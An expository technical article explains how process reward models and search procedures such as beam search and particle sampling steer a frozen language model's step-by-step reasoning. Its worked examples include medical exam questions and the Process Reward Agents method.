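# Steering a frozen language model with step rewards grounded in domain knowledge

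## What it means to steer a model without retraining it

Steering with step rewards is a way to get better answers from a large language model without changing the model. While the model writes its reasoning, a second model, the judge, scores each step, and a search procedure continues only from the better-scoring steps. The method depends on accurate scores, and in specialised fields the judge often needs outside evidence, such as clinical guidelines, to produce them. The most developed case is in medicine, where Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning*, attached this kind of judge to several small language models answering medical exam questions.

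### Policies and frozen weights

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule draws one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this loop in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions so as to collect reward. The state is the prompt x together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A *policy* gives a probability to each possible action in each state, so a language model is a policy, usually written π. The probability that it writes a text y of n tokens is a product:

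π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The unit in this formula does not have to be a token. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses a whole step instead, and treats the policy as a map from the problem and the steps so far to the next step. Because the draw is random, a policy that starts repeatedly from the same place writes different continuations, some better than others, which makes it possible to select among them.

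The model computes the probabilities using its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. A *frozen* model is one whose weights nobody changes while it is in use, though it may have been fine-tuned beforehand. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a single fixed model to write all their solutions, but they first fine-tuned it to put each step on its own line. To separate the steps, Sohn and colleagues instead prompt the policy to begin each one with the word "Step" and a number.

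A developer who wants different behaviour from a language model can intervene in four places:

- The weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples or rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, raised a seven-billion-weight model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by training it with step rewards.
- The prompt. Instructions, worked examples or documents change the text from which the model computes its probabilities.
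- The internal activations, meaning the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. A program can add to them or overwrite them while the model runs.
- The choice among candidates. The policy writes several continuations and something outside it decides which to keep.

Steering with step rewards means choosing among candidates without changing the model's weights, prompt or activations. Sohn and colleagues point out that all outputs therefore remain within the model's original distribution. This is true in the sense that the model wrote every selected step, but selection changes how often each answer comes out, which is its purpose.

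### One question in three steps

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, discuss an exam question about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. In a simplified version, the question asks which abnormality of the fetus explains the excess. The options include duodenal atresia, a blockage of the upper intestine, and posterior urethral valves, folds of tissue that obstruct the outflow of urine. Suppose that a policy writes:

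1. The volume of amniotic fluid is well above normal, so this is polyhydramnios.
2. Posterior urethral valves cause polyhydramnios.
3. The answer is posterior urethral valves.

The second line is wrong. Much of the amniotic fluid is fetal urine, so a urinary tract obstruction leads to too little fluid. The right answer is duodenal atresia. The third line is also wrong because it follows from the second.

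Each numbered line is a *step*, one unit of reasoning that a judge scores as a whole. Step boundaries are a matter of convention. Most systems cut at a fixed marker such as "Step 1", though Pan and colleagues also describe methods that place the boundary where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. A *trace*, τ = (s₁, s₂, s₃), is the sequence of steps written for one question, and a *partial trace* is its beginning, such as (s₁, s₂). Sohn and colleagues count the final answer as the last step.

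A *step reward* is a number given to one step, based on the question and the steps before it. A competent judge might give these three steps 0.95, 0.08 and 0.05 (invented figures). The third score is low because, by a common convention, a step that relies on an earlier critical error also scores low. Yun and colleagues told their human raters to give such steps zero. A model trained to produce step rewards is called a process reward model, or PRM. An *outcome reward* is a single score for a completed trace. Here it would be close to zero and wouldn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

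An outcome reward can also be high when the reasoning is bad. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he needs for two days. Their model correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is correct. A reward based only on the final answer would accept this solution. In the amniotic fluid question, a policy could likewise pick duodenal atresia after a false statement about what that condition does, and a doctor who relied on the explanation would learn something untrue.

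The last distinction is whether rewards come after the trace is complete (*post hoc*) or during generation (*online*). A post hoc judge can mark step 2 as bad and push the whole trace down the ranking, but the policy has already built step 3 on it, and the sound first step is discarded with the rest. An online judge can change what the policy writes next. After step 1, the policy might offer two candidates for step 2, the false sentence about urethral valves and a sentence saying that a fetus with duodenal atresia cannot pass swallowed fluid through its gut. The judge scores both, the search drops the false one, and the policy writes step 3 from the one that remains.

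### The methods used for comparison

Experiments on step rewards measure their gains against a handful of simpler methods, and most of these also leave the weights alone.

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt of a 540-billion-weight model, which then did better on GSM8K than a fine-tuned GPT-3 whose answers a separate verifier had ranked. The method produces one trace and uses no judge, but a judge can score the steps in that trace.

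*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples many such traces and returns the most common final answer. It is a strong baseline even though it needs no labels, additional training or second model. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, a model prompted with five examples got 77.7% of GSM8K problems wrong with a single sample and 41.5% wrong with voting over 96 samples. If the policy's most frequent answer is wrong, however, more samples make the error more stable. Votes can also be counted only when answers match exactly, which suits multiple choice better than an open-ended diagnosis.

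Best-of-N selects by score instead of by vote. The policy writes N complete traces, a reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring trace is the output. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used this method with a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right. A PRM can also score the traces if its step scores are combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues take the lowest. The trace above would score about 0.004 by the product and 0.05 by the minimum.

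Self-consistency and best-of-N can disagree. Suppose the model generates five traces for the amniotic fluid question. Three end in urethral valves, with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and two end in duodenal atresia, with scores of 0.70 and 0.60. Self-consistency returns urethral valves by three votes to two, while best-of-N returns duodenal atresia, which has the highest score, 0.70. A hybrid that adds up the scores for each answer also returns duodenal atresia, by 1.30 to 0.35. The hybrid's benefit seems to depend on the setting. Uesato and colleagues found that it cut final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring sample, whereas Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement.

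Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies a model with knowledge it lacks by searching for relevant documents that the model then uses to write its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, presented it as a fine-tuning method. In the comparisons with step rewards, the model is frozen and the documents are added to its prompt. Sohn and colleagues object that this lengthens the prompt without ensuring that the model uses the right passage at the right moment, and that it offers no way to catch mistakes the model has already made. Their own design gives the documents to the judge instead of the model writing the answer.

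### Why the judge needs domain evidence

Some steps can be checked using only the rules of the system in which they occur. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) contains a four-line proof that A implies (B implies A). Two lines are assumptions, one repeats an earlier line, and the last cites the rule that permits it and the lines to which the rule applies. A short program can confirm each line without knowing what A and B stand for. Compilers similarly reject lines of code that break the rules of the language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a programmatic test, which checks a step, from a PRM, which only predicts whether the step is good and whose predictions a policy can learn to exploit.

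The second step, about urethral valves, can't be checked that way. It is a grammatical sentence with real medical terms in a plausible order. To reject it, a judge needs knowledge of what the valves obstruct and where amniotic fluid comes from, or a text that states the connection. Yun and colleagues report that a conventional PRM, working without documents, gave the corresponding step a relatively high reward. Their own judge had a retrieved passage stating that the valves lead to too little fluid, and its scores fell sharply at exactly that step. The developers chose this single case to demonstrate their method, but it shows the mechanism clearly. Other medical steps are harder to judge because the evidence is scattered across research papers, national guidelines and individual hospitals' protocols, all of which change.

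Sometimes the missing evidence is about the patient. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024), a PRM scores each sentence in clinical notes drafted by a language model. One sentence starts a patient with neck strain on ibuprofen, with an ice pack, a heat wrap and a neck brace. This is unremarkable as general medicine, but the PRM gave the sentence 0.0067 out of 1. According to the accompanying explanation, the draft had invented treatments. Detecting that error requires information about the actual consultation, which no textbook contains.

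Whether a program can reliably check a reasoning step depends on whether the step is written in a formal language, not simply on whether the subject is mathematics or medicine. Uesato and colleagues worked on arithmetic for schoolchildren, but they had no reliable program for checking intermediate steps in ordinary English, so they paid people to do it. Medicine adds a further difficulty because raters need to know the relevant facts as well as reason well.

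### From school arithmetic to clinical questions

Research on step rewards for language models began with mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes. Without reward models, training on human-written solutions and training on final answers alone gave similar rates of wrong answers, 22.3% and 23.5%. The reasoning differed more. When the final answer was correct, the reasoning still contained a mistake in 11.4% of cases after training on written solutions and 19.8% after training on final answers, although these figures come from noisy human ratings. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then collected about 800,000 human step labels on harder problems. Their process reward model (PRM), used to choose among many solutions from a fixed model, picked a correct one for 78.2%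 of a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. They attribute the apparent conflict with the DeepMind result to scale, because a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback. Human labels at that scale are expensive, and by December 2023 Wang and colleagues had replaced them with automatic labels, computed from how often sampled continuations of a step reach the right answer.

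Yun and colleagues followed with a medical judge in June 2025, which consults retrieved documents but scores only finished traces. Process Reward Agents, which Sohn and colleagues released in April 2026, moved retrieval and scoring into generation. Its new element was an online judge with access to medical evidence. Uesato and colleagues had already tried choosing step by step in 2022, and in those early experiments final-answer error was 1 to 2% higher than with ranking whole solutions, so online selection does not guarantee an improvement. Later work has extended step judging to other material. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a judge to assess both the logic of a step and its support in retrieved passages, but it uses the scores to update the policy, which is then no longer frozen. *BioPRM* (2026) judges laboratory protocols in biology, giving a verdict on each step, a label for the type of error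 and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

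## What ideal step rewards would achieve, and what they cannot

Step rewards are imperfect in practice, but the ideal case shows the most they could achieve. With exact knowledge of how well the frozen policy does from each point in a trace, a search could sample from the best distribution of answers that the policy allows, often using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to sample whole traces. Defining "best" also shows what no judge can achieve.

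### The objective and its solution

The obvious aim is to maximise the expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this is a poor aim for a language model. The distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect. The model loses its variety, and the spread of its answers no longer indicates how uncertain it is. Korbak and his co-authors concede that for some tasks only the best output matters, and an exam question with one right option may be such a task. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

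J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the frozen policy, π is any other distribution over traces y for the prompt x, and E_π is the average over traces drawn from π. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π₀.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

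For each trace drawn from the new distribution π, we can compute how many times more probable it is under π than under the frozen policy π₀. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over many draws. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to a trace that has zero probability under π₀.

One distribution maximises this objective:

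π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*. Korbak and his co-authors interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the frozen policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same identity for agents built on black-box models.

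Suppose, using invented figures, that the frozen policy answers the amniotic fluid question with urethral valves 60% of the time and with duodenal atresia, the right answer, 40% of the time. The right answer earns 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is then about 7.39 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so the share of duodenal atresia rises to 0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6), or 83%. The objective is 0.40 for the frozen policy, 0.54 for a policy that is always right and 0.63 for the reweighted one. The always-right policy scores lower than the reweighted one because it incurs a larger penalty for departing from the frozen policy. With β at 0.1, the share of duodenal atresia exceeds 99.9%, and as β approaches zero, the solution approaches the frozen policy's distribution restricted to traces with reward 1.

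Fine-tuning and selection can both aim at π*. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution close to π*, while selection keeps the weights fixed and chooses samples to approximate it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N also approaches the optimum as texts grow long, if N is about the exponential of the allowed KL divergence. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens. Real language models don't draw tokens independently, so the result makes best-of-N's good performance less surprising but doesn't guarantee it.

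### From whole traces to single steps

The solution gives probabilities to completed traces, but a policy writes one step at a time, and the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, connect the two with a value function. Write w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) for the weight of a completed trace. The *value* of a partial trace is the average weight of its completions when the frozen policy continues without guidance:

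V(s₁, …, sₜ) = E_π₀[w(y) | s₁, …, sₜ]

The value of a completed trace is its own weight, and the value before the first step is Z. To sample from π*, multiply the policy's probability for each possible next step by a ratio of values:

π*(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) = π₀(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) · V(s₁, …, sₜ) / V(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Multiplying this equation over all the steps of a trace shows why it works. The policy's probabilities multiply to π₀(y | x). Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only the last value, w(y), and the first, Z, remain, and the product is π₀(y | x) · w(y) / Z, which is π*. In practice, rescaling the products to sum to one has the same effect as computing the denominator separately.

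When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be the weight. The target is then the policy's distribution over right answers, and the value of a partial trace is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly.

Attaching a value function to a frozen language model is an older idea. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues trained a separate small model to predict the final reward from a partial response. During generation, they multiplied the probability of each candidate token by exp(λV), where V is the expected reward, not the expected weight, and a larger λ steers more strongly. This rule is the optimal solution to an objective defined for one token at a time.

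The two rules can give different results. For example, if one partial trace is certain to earn a reward of 0.5 and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, their expected rewards are the same. But with β at 0.5, the average weight is 2.7 for the first trace and 4.2 for the second, so the whole-trace solution favours the second.

Mudgal and colleagues also applied their value function to blocks of tokens, which is closer to choosing among reasoning steps. They sampled K candidate blocks, kept the one with the highest value and continued from there. This matched the reward from choosing the best of K whole responses, but with a K up to ten times smaller. Their rewards measured qualities such as response length and helpfulness, so the experiments don't show that the method improves reasoning.

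Exact values are rarely available because computing them usually means averaging over an enormous number of continuations. Developers therefore train a model to estimate them, but small errors can accumulate over a long trace. Rohatgi and colleagues counter this by backtracking, or occasionally removing a step already written. Even exact values are not enough if the search misuses them. The same researchers construct a case in which beam search, which keeps only the highest-valued partial traces, gets less reward than sampling from π*.

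### Ten letters, and the meaning of coverage

The saving is easy to calculate for a toy policy that draws each letter of a string from a, b and c with equal probability. Rohatgi and colleagues devised this example to show how small errors in the values add up, but the calculation here uses exact values. A string earns 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. Of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-letter strings, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are valid. The target distribution gives each valid string the same probability.

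A sampler without step rewards writes all ten letters, checks the string, and starts again if it finds a c. A string is valid with probability (2/3)¹⁰, about 1.7%, so the sampler needs on average about 58 tries, or 577 letters.

The exact value of a partial string with h letters and no c is (2/3)¹⁰⁻ʰ. It is 0.017 before the first letter, 0.13 after five letters, 0.67 after nine and 1 at the end. Once a c appears, the value stays at zero. At each position, therefore, a and b have equal values and c has a value of zero. The guided sampler draws letters at each position until it gets an a or b, which takes 1.5 draws on average, or 15 for the whole string. The other sampler produces exactly the same distribution but draws 577 letters on average.

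*Coverage* explains the difference. It describes how much probability the frozen policy already gives to the outputs that the target distribution favours, and it can refer to whole traces or to single steps:

C_seq = the largest ratio π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all traces

C_step = the largest ratio π*(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / π₀(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) over all steps

A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the letter example, a valid string has probability 1/1,024 under the target and 1/59,049 under the policy, so C_seq is about 58. A valid letter has probability 1/2 under the target and 1/3 under the policy, so C_step is 1.5. The number of tries needed when rejecting whole traces grows with C_seq, while the number of draws needed for exact step-by-step guidance grows with C_step times the number of steps. For strings of 100 letters, rejecting whole traces takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ tries on average,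 and step-by-step guidance takes about 150 draws.

A better method for choosing among completed traces would not close this gap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that receives rewards only for completed traces needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to C_seq.

The letter example is favourable to step rewards because the difficulty is spread evenly over ten easy choices. In many reasoning problems, the difficulty is less evenly spread. If every good trace must contain one particular insight, and the policy writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C_step is around 10,000. Exact guidance will identify the insight when it appears, but the policy still has to write thousands of candidates first.

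### Correct steps and promising steps

A value describes what the policy is likely to do next. Many judges measure something else, namely whether the step is right, and research papers use the name process reward model for both. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial trace as the probability that the final answer will be correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead has the model predict whether each step is correct, and notes that other work treats such models as value functions. Three invented candidates for the second step of the amniotic fluid question show how far the two can diverge:

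| Candidate step | Correct? | Chance that the policy then answers duodenal atresia |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the amniotic fluid is fetal urine. | Yes | 0.20 |
| The fetus removes amniotic fluid by swallowing it. | Yes | 0.90 |
| Duodenal atresia makes the fetus produce more urine. | No | 0.95 |

The first sentence is true, but it steers this policy toward the urinary tract, and most continuations end in the wrong answer, urethral valves. The third is false but leads to the right answer. A judge of correctness would reject the third sentence and have no basis for ranking the second above the first, while a value function would rank the third highest.

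In another case, Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for a one-sentence story without the letter e, and only 6 of 10,000 unguided responses met the conditions. They then blocked any token that would immediately break the rule. In one resulting story, a character "wants to buy two hamburgars". The sentence breaks no rule up to "hamburg", but its natural continuation needs an e. A value function would have given that partial sentence a low score before the model reached the forbidden letter.

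Correctness and value also behave differently over time. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assigns correctness to partial traces instead of isolated steps, because it is unclear what correctness means for a step built on an error. Under that convention, a trace stays incorrect after its first error, but its value can recover, for instance if the policy later corrects the mistake.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the disagreement on mathematics problems. They sampled continuations from each step, marked the step correct if at least one reached the right answer, and compared these marks with human labels. Agreement was between 61% and 67%, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. It was lower for a general-purpose model with 32 billion weights than for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.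 Part of the reason is that a capable model can recover from a false step. Using another language model to discount continuations that had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step raised agreement for all seven models, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the marking rule, since a single lucky continuation is enough to mark a step correct.

According to the theory, value is the right quantity to use if the only goal is to get more right answers from one frozen policy. But value is specific to that policy, so a step that is promising for a strong model may be a dead end for a weak one. It also depends entirely on the final reward. If that reward checks only the answer, steering with exact values will leave lucky but faulty reasoning as common among the right answers as it was without steering. Better value estimates would not fix this, because the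 fault is in the reward.

A step's correctness does not depend on the policy, so it is a more natural target for a judge that has to serve several models or protect readers of the explanation. Sohn and colleagues trained their judge to score correctness, using labels from a larger model that classified each step as correct or incorrect based on retrieved documents. Their search adds up these scores, so the guarantee for exact values does not cover their method, even if every score were perfect. Experiments have to show whether correctness is a good enough guide to promising traces.

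### What selection cannot supply

The *support* of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. The formula for π* multiplies the frozen policy's probability for each trace by a weight, so a trace outside that policy's support still has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that cannot produce a useful step from one that can but happened not to. If each draw produces a useful step with probability q, then k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 1%, 16 candidates contain no useful step 85% of the time, and 64 contain none 53% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes such misses less likely, but if q is zero, neither more candidates nor a better judge will help.

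Outputs with a probability of exactly zero are rarer than this suggests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, gives every allowed finite text a positive probability. Zeros arise when the sampling rule excludes tokens, for example by drawing only from the most probable ones. Without such exclusions, the support contains practically everything, including the right diagnosis, the same diagnosis with a fabricated reason, and completely irrelevant text. An output in the support can still be too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples.

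Best-of-N can output a trace only if that trace is among the N samples, so the method can raise any trace's probability at most N-fold. Choosing among b candidates at every step can raise it at most b-fold per step, or bᵀ-fold over T steps. The limit is a factor of 64 with 64 whole traces, but about a million with 16 candidates at each of five steps. Step-by-step selection can therefore find much rarer traces, provided that the judge scores the right step highest each time.

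Sohn and colleagues' method changes the probabilities of the policy's outputs but, like every method that only selects, adds no new outputs to the support. Their claim that outputs stay within the policy's original distribution is therefore right only in terms of support. With their judge, the smallest model they tested rose from 28.4% to 54.1% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, which could not have happened if the distribution of its answers had stayed the same.

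Mudgal and colleagues also measure the change in distribution, using an upper bound on the KL divergence that selection causes: log K − (K − 1)/K for each choice of the best among K samples, summed over successive blocks. For ten successive choices among four candidates, the bound is 6.4. They limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 because policies show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. Staying within the support does not make a system safe, because the support includes false and harmful texts, and a judge that scores a false claim highly can make it common.

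A flawless judge can only choose among the answers sampled from the policy. Xie and colleagues tested best-of-8 selection on four sets of mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter policy that averaged 72.7% with a single answer. At least one of the eight samples was right for 81.8% of problems, which is the ceiling for any method that returns one of them. Their judge reached 75.9%, about a third of the way from the single-answer score to the ceiling, and majority voting reached 75.8%. A better judge could gain up to about six more points from the same samples. Solving the remaining 18% of problems would require more samples or a better policy.

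Multiple-choice questions partly hide this limit, because even a policy with no information about a disease will sometimes pick the right letter. An open question about a drug approved after the policy's training is harder. A judge with access to the current guideline can reject every outdated recommendation, but it cannot give the policy the new drug's name. Someone has to add the guideline to the policy's prompt or change its weights.

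## Choosing among candidate steps during generation

A search can only choose among steps that the frozen policy writes, but someone still has to decide how many candidates to draw, how many to keep and how to combine their scores. The usual procedures differ in what they keep and what they cost:

| Procedure | What it keeps | Cost of a trace with T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | The best of k candidates | kT steps written and scored |
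| Beam search | The best B partial traces, each extended b ways | About B × b × T steps written and scored |
| Particle sampling | N partial traces, drawn at random in favour of high scores | NT steps written and scored |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The whole tree of steps, with running statistics | Often 16 to 128 rounds, each adding steps |
| Token-level reweighting | One trace | k judge scores for every steered token |

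All of these procedures need varied candidates. If the policy generates nearly the same sentence 16 times, the judge has little to choose between. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out that reinforcement learning reduces this variety by concentrating a model's probability on a few high-reward answers. They add an incentive for exploration to the training, which helps only if it happens before the policy is frozen.

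### Greedy choice and beam search

Greedy choice draws k candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs only a judge that can score a partial trace. It can't undo a choice, so a step that scores well stays in the trace even if it doesn't lead to a solution.

Beam search keeps B partial traces instead of one. The policy extends each with b candidate steps, and the search ranks all B × b results together and keeps the best B. With B = 1, this is greedy choice.

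Suppose that a policy writes four first steps, W, X, Y and Z, which score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The continuations of W score 0.3 and 0.4, those of X score 0.9 and 0.8, and a trace's total is the sum of its step scores. Greedy choice keeps W, then takes its better continuation and ends at 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. A beam of two keeps both W and X and compares four traces:

- W, then 0.3: total 1.2
- W, then 0.4: total 1.3
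- X, then 0.9: total 1.6
- X, then 0.8: total 1.5

The beam keeps the two traces that begin with X and returns the one with 1.6. Finding this better result required scoring eight steps instead of six. Dropping Y and Z did no harm here, because no step can score above 1 and a two-step trace from Y could reach 1.4 at most. In a longer trace, though, Y might lead to several excellent steps that a beam of two would never reach. Both surviving traces also begin with X, so if the judge was wrong about that step, both are wrong.

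### Combining the scores of a trace

The sum is only one way to turn step scores into a score for the trace. scorio, a software library for choosing among sampled answers, offers the mean, minimum, maximum, product and last score, and uses the last score by default. Three invented traces show how the rules differ:

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.6 | Five steps at 0.95 | Five steps: 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 |
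|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.00 | 4.75 | 3.90 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

Only the sum ranks the ten mediocre steps first. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the sum is the expected number of correct steps, so a long trace can score well despite many errors. The product favors shorter traces. Ten steps at 0.94 have a product of 0.54, less than the 0.59 of five steps at 0.90. That is reasonable if every extra step is another chance to go wrong, but it also lowers the score of a trace that only spells out its reasoning in more detail.

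The single bad step in the right-hand column sharply lowers the minimum and the product but doesn't affect the maximum. It lowers the mean less, especially in a longer trace. With 19 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1, for example, the mean is still 0.91. Using the last score makes sense for a judge that estimates the chance of eventual success, because its latest estimate takes into account everything written so far. If the judge assesses each step separately, the last score doesn't reflect the earlier steps.

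Sohn and colleagues compared four of these rules on MedQA, using one trained judge to rank finished traces. The mean gave 77.6% accuracy, the maximum 77.5%, the last score 75.7% and the minimum 74.3%. Majority voting without a judge gave 74.8%. The poor result for the minimum is surprising, since *Math-Shepherd* and *Med-PRM* both use it. A likely reason is that one mistaken low score can give a good trace a low rank. The comparison did not include the sum.

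### The search loop of Process Reward Agents

During generation, Sohn and colleagues do use the sum. Their search is a beam of width 4 with 16 continuations for each trace, and one round for one question goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 candidates for the next step of each of the four partial traces, 64 in all.
2. The judge gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, in the main experiments after retrieving medical documents.
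3. The program adds this score to the total of the trace that the candidate extends.
4. The program keeps the four traces with the highest totals and prunes the other 60. All four may descend from the same parent.

The rounds stop when all four traces in the beam have reached a final answer. The trace with the highest total supplies the answer.

Neither the published equation nor the pseudocode corrects for length. The cumulative reward is R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ, and the pseudocode ranks traces by this running total without dividing by the number of steps. While all traces are unfinished, they have the same number of steps, so the sum and the mean rank them identically. The two rankings can differ once some traces finish early. A trace that ends after five steps at 0.95 each has a total of 4.75. Another that continues at 0.6 per step has only 3.0 after five steps, but it reaches 4.8 after eight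 and ranks higher.

That can happen only if the weaker trace stays among the best four in every round, against up to 63 others, so the effect is probably small. Its size is unknown because Sohn and colleagues tested the other rules only on finished traces. Dividing by the number of steps would remove the advantage of length, but it could favour traces that answer early, while their average is still high.

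For traces of six steps, a beam search with 64 candidates per round generates 384 steps, as many as 64 complete traces contain. Sohn and colleagues therefore compare their method with self-consistency over 64 samples. This equalises only the number of steps the policy generates. The beam search also needs at least 384 judgements and, if it retrieves documents for every candidate, 384 searches, while majority voting needs neither.

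Processing a benchmark's questions one at a time would leave hardware idle, with the policy waiting for the retriever and the retriever for the judge. Sohn and colleagues instead put all active questions into one global queue and tag each with the stage it is waiting for: writing, retrieval or scoring. On every pass, the program groups the questions by tag and sends each group to the appropriate model as a single batch. A question that needs documents for its third step and one that needs the policy to write its sixth go into different batches, then return to the queue with new tags. Batching raises the number of questions answered per hour, but it does much less for a user with one question, which still has to go through every stage in order.

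### Sampling in proportion to reward

Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring candidates, while particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, choose partly at random. They keep N partial traces, called particles, and repeat three operations. The policy adds a step to each particle, the judge's scores become weights, and the program draws N particles from the weighted set with replacement. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes these operations as propagating, weighting and resampling. Resampling may draw a high-weight particle several times and a low-weight one not at all.

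For the first steps in the beam example, sampling in proportion to the scores gives W a 41% chance on each draw, X 32%, Y 18% and Z 9%. Giannone and colleagues exponentiate the scores first, which makes the chances more even, at 34%, 28%, 21% and 17%. The beam of two excluded Y and Z.

The random draw has a purpose. Beam search looks for the trace with the highest score, whereas particle sampling tries to reproduce the ideal distribution π*, in which good but different traces all keep some probability. In the version that Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse, a particle's weight is its new value divided by its old one. Earlier resampling has already taken account of the old value, so only the change should count. They prove that after T steps the gap between the sampled distribution and the ideal one, measured as the largest difference in the probability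 of any set of outputs, is at most

√(T² · C_step · (1 + E) / N)

C_step is the step-level coverage coefficient, and E measures how far the judge's estimates are from the exact values. When coverage is good and the estimates are accurate, a moderate number of particles is enough. The particles can run in parallel, unlike a search that backtracks.

The guarantee is loose. For the ten-letter strings without a c, C_step is 1.5 and exact values make E zero, yet by the formula, keeping the gap below 0.1 would take 15,000 particles. Exact step-by-step guidance needed only 15 letter draws on average. Part of the excess comes from the method itself, since Golowich and colleagues also prove that the standard method can need on the order of √T particles even with a perfect judge. They remove this problem by adding a step that rejects some candidates before they enter the next set.

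In experiments on mathematics problems with 32 particles, accuracy was often higher when the judge's scores were estimated to be further from the true values. The theory predicted how faithfully the method samples, but not how often it gets the right answer.

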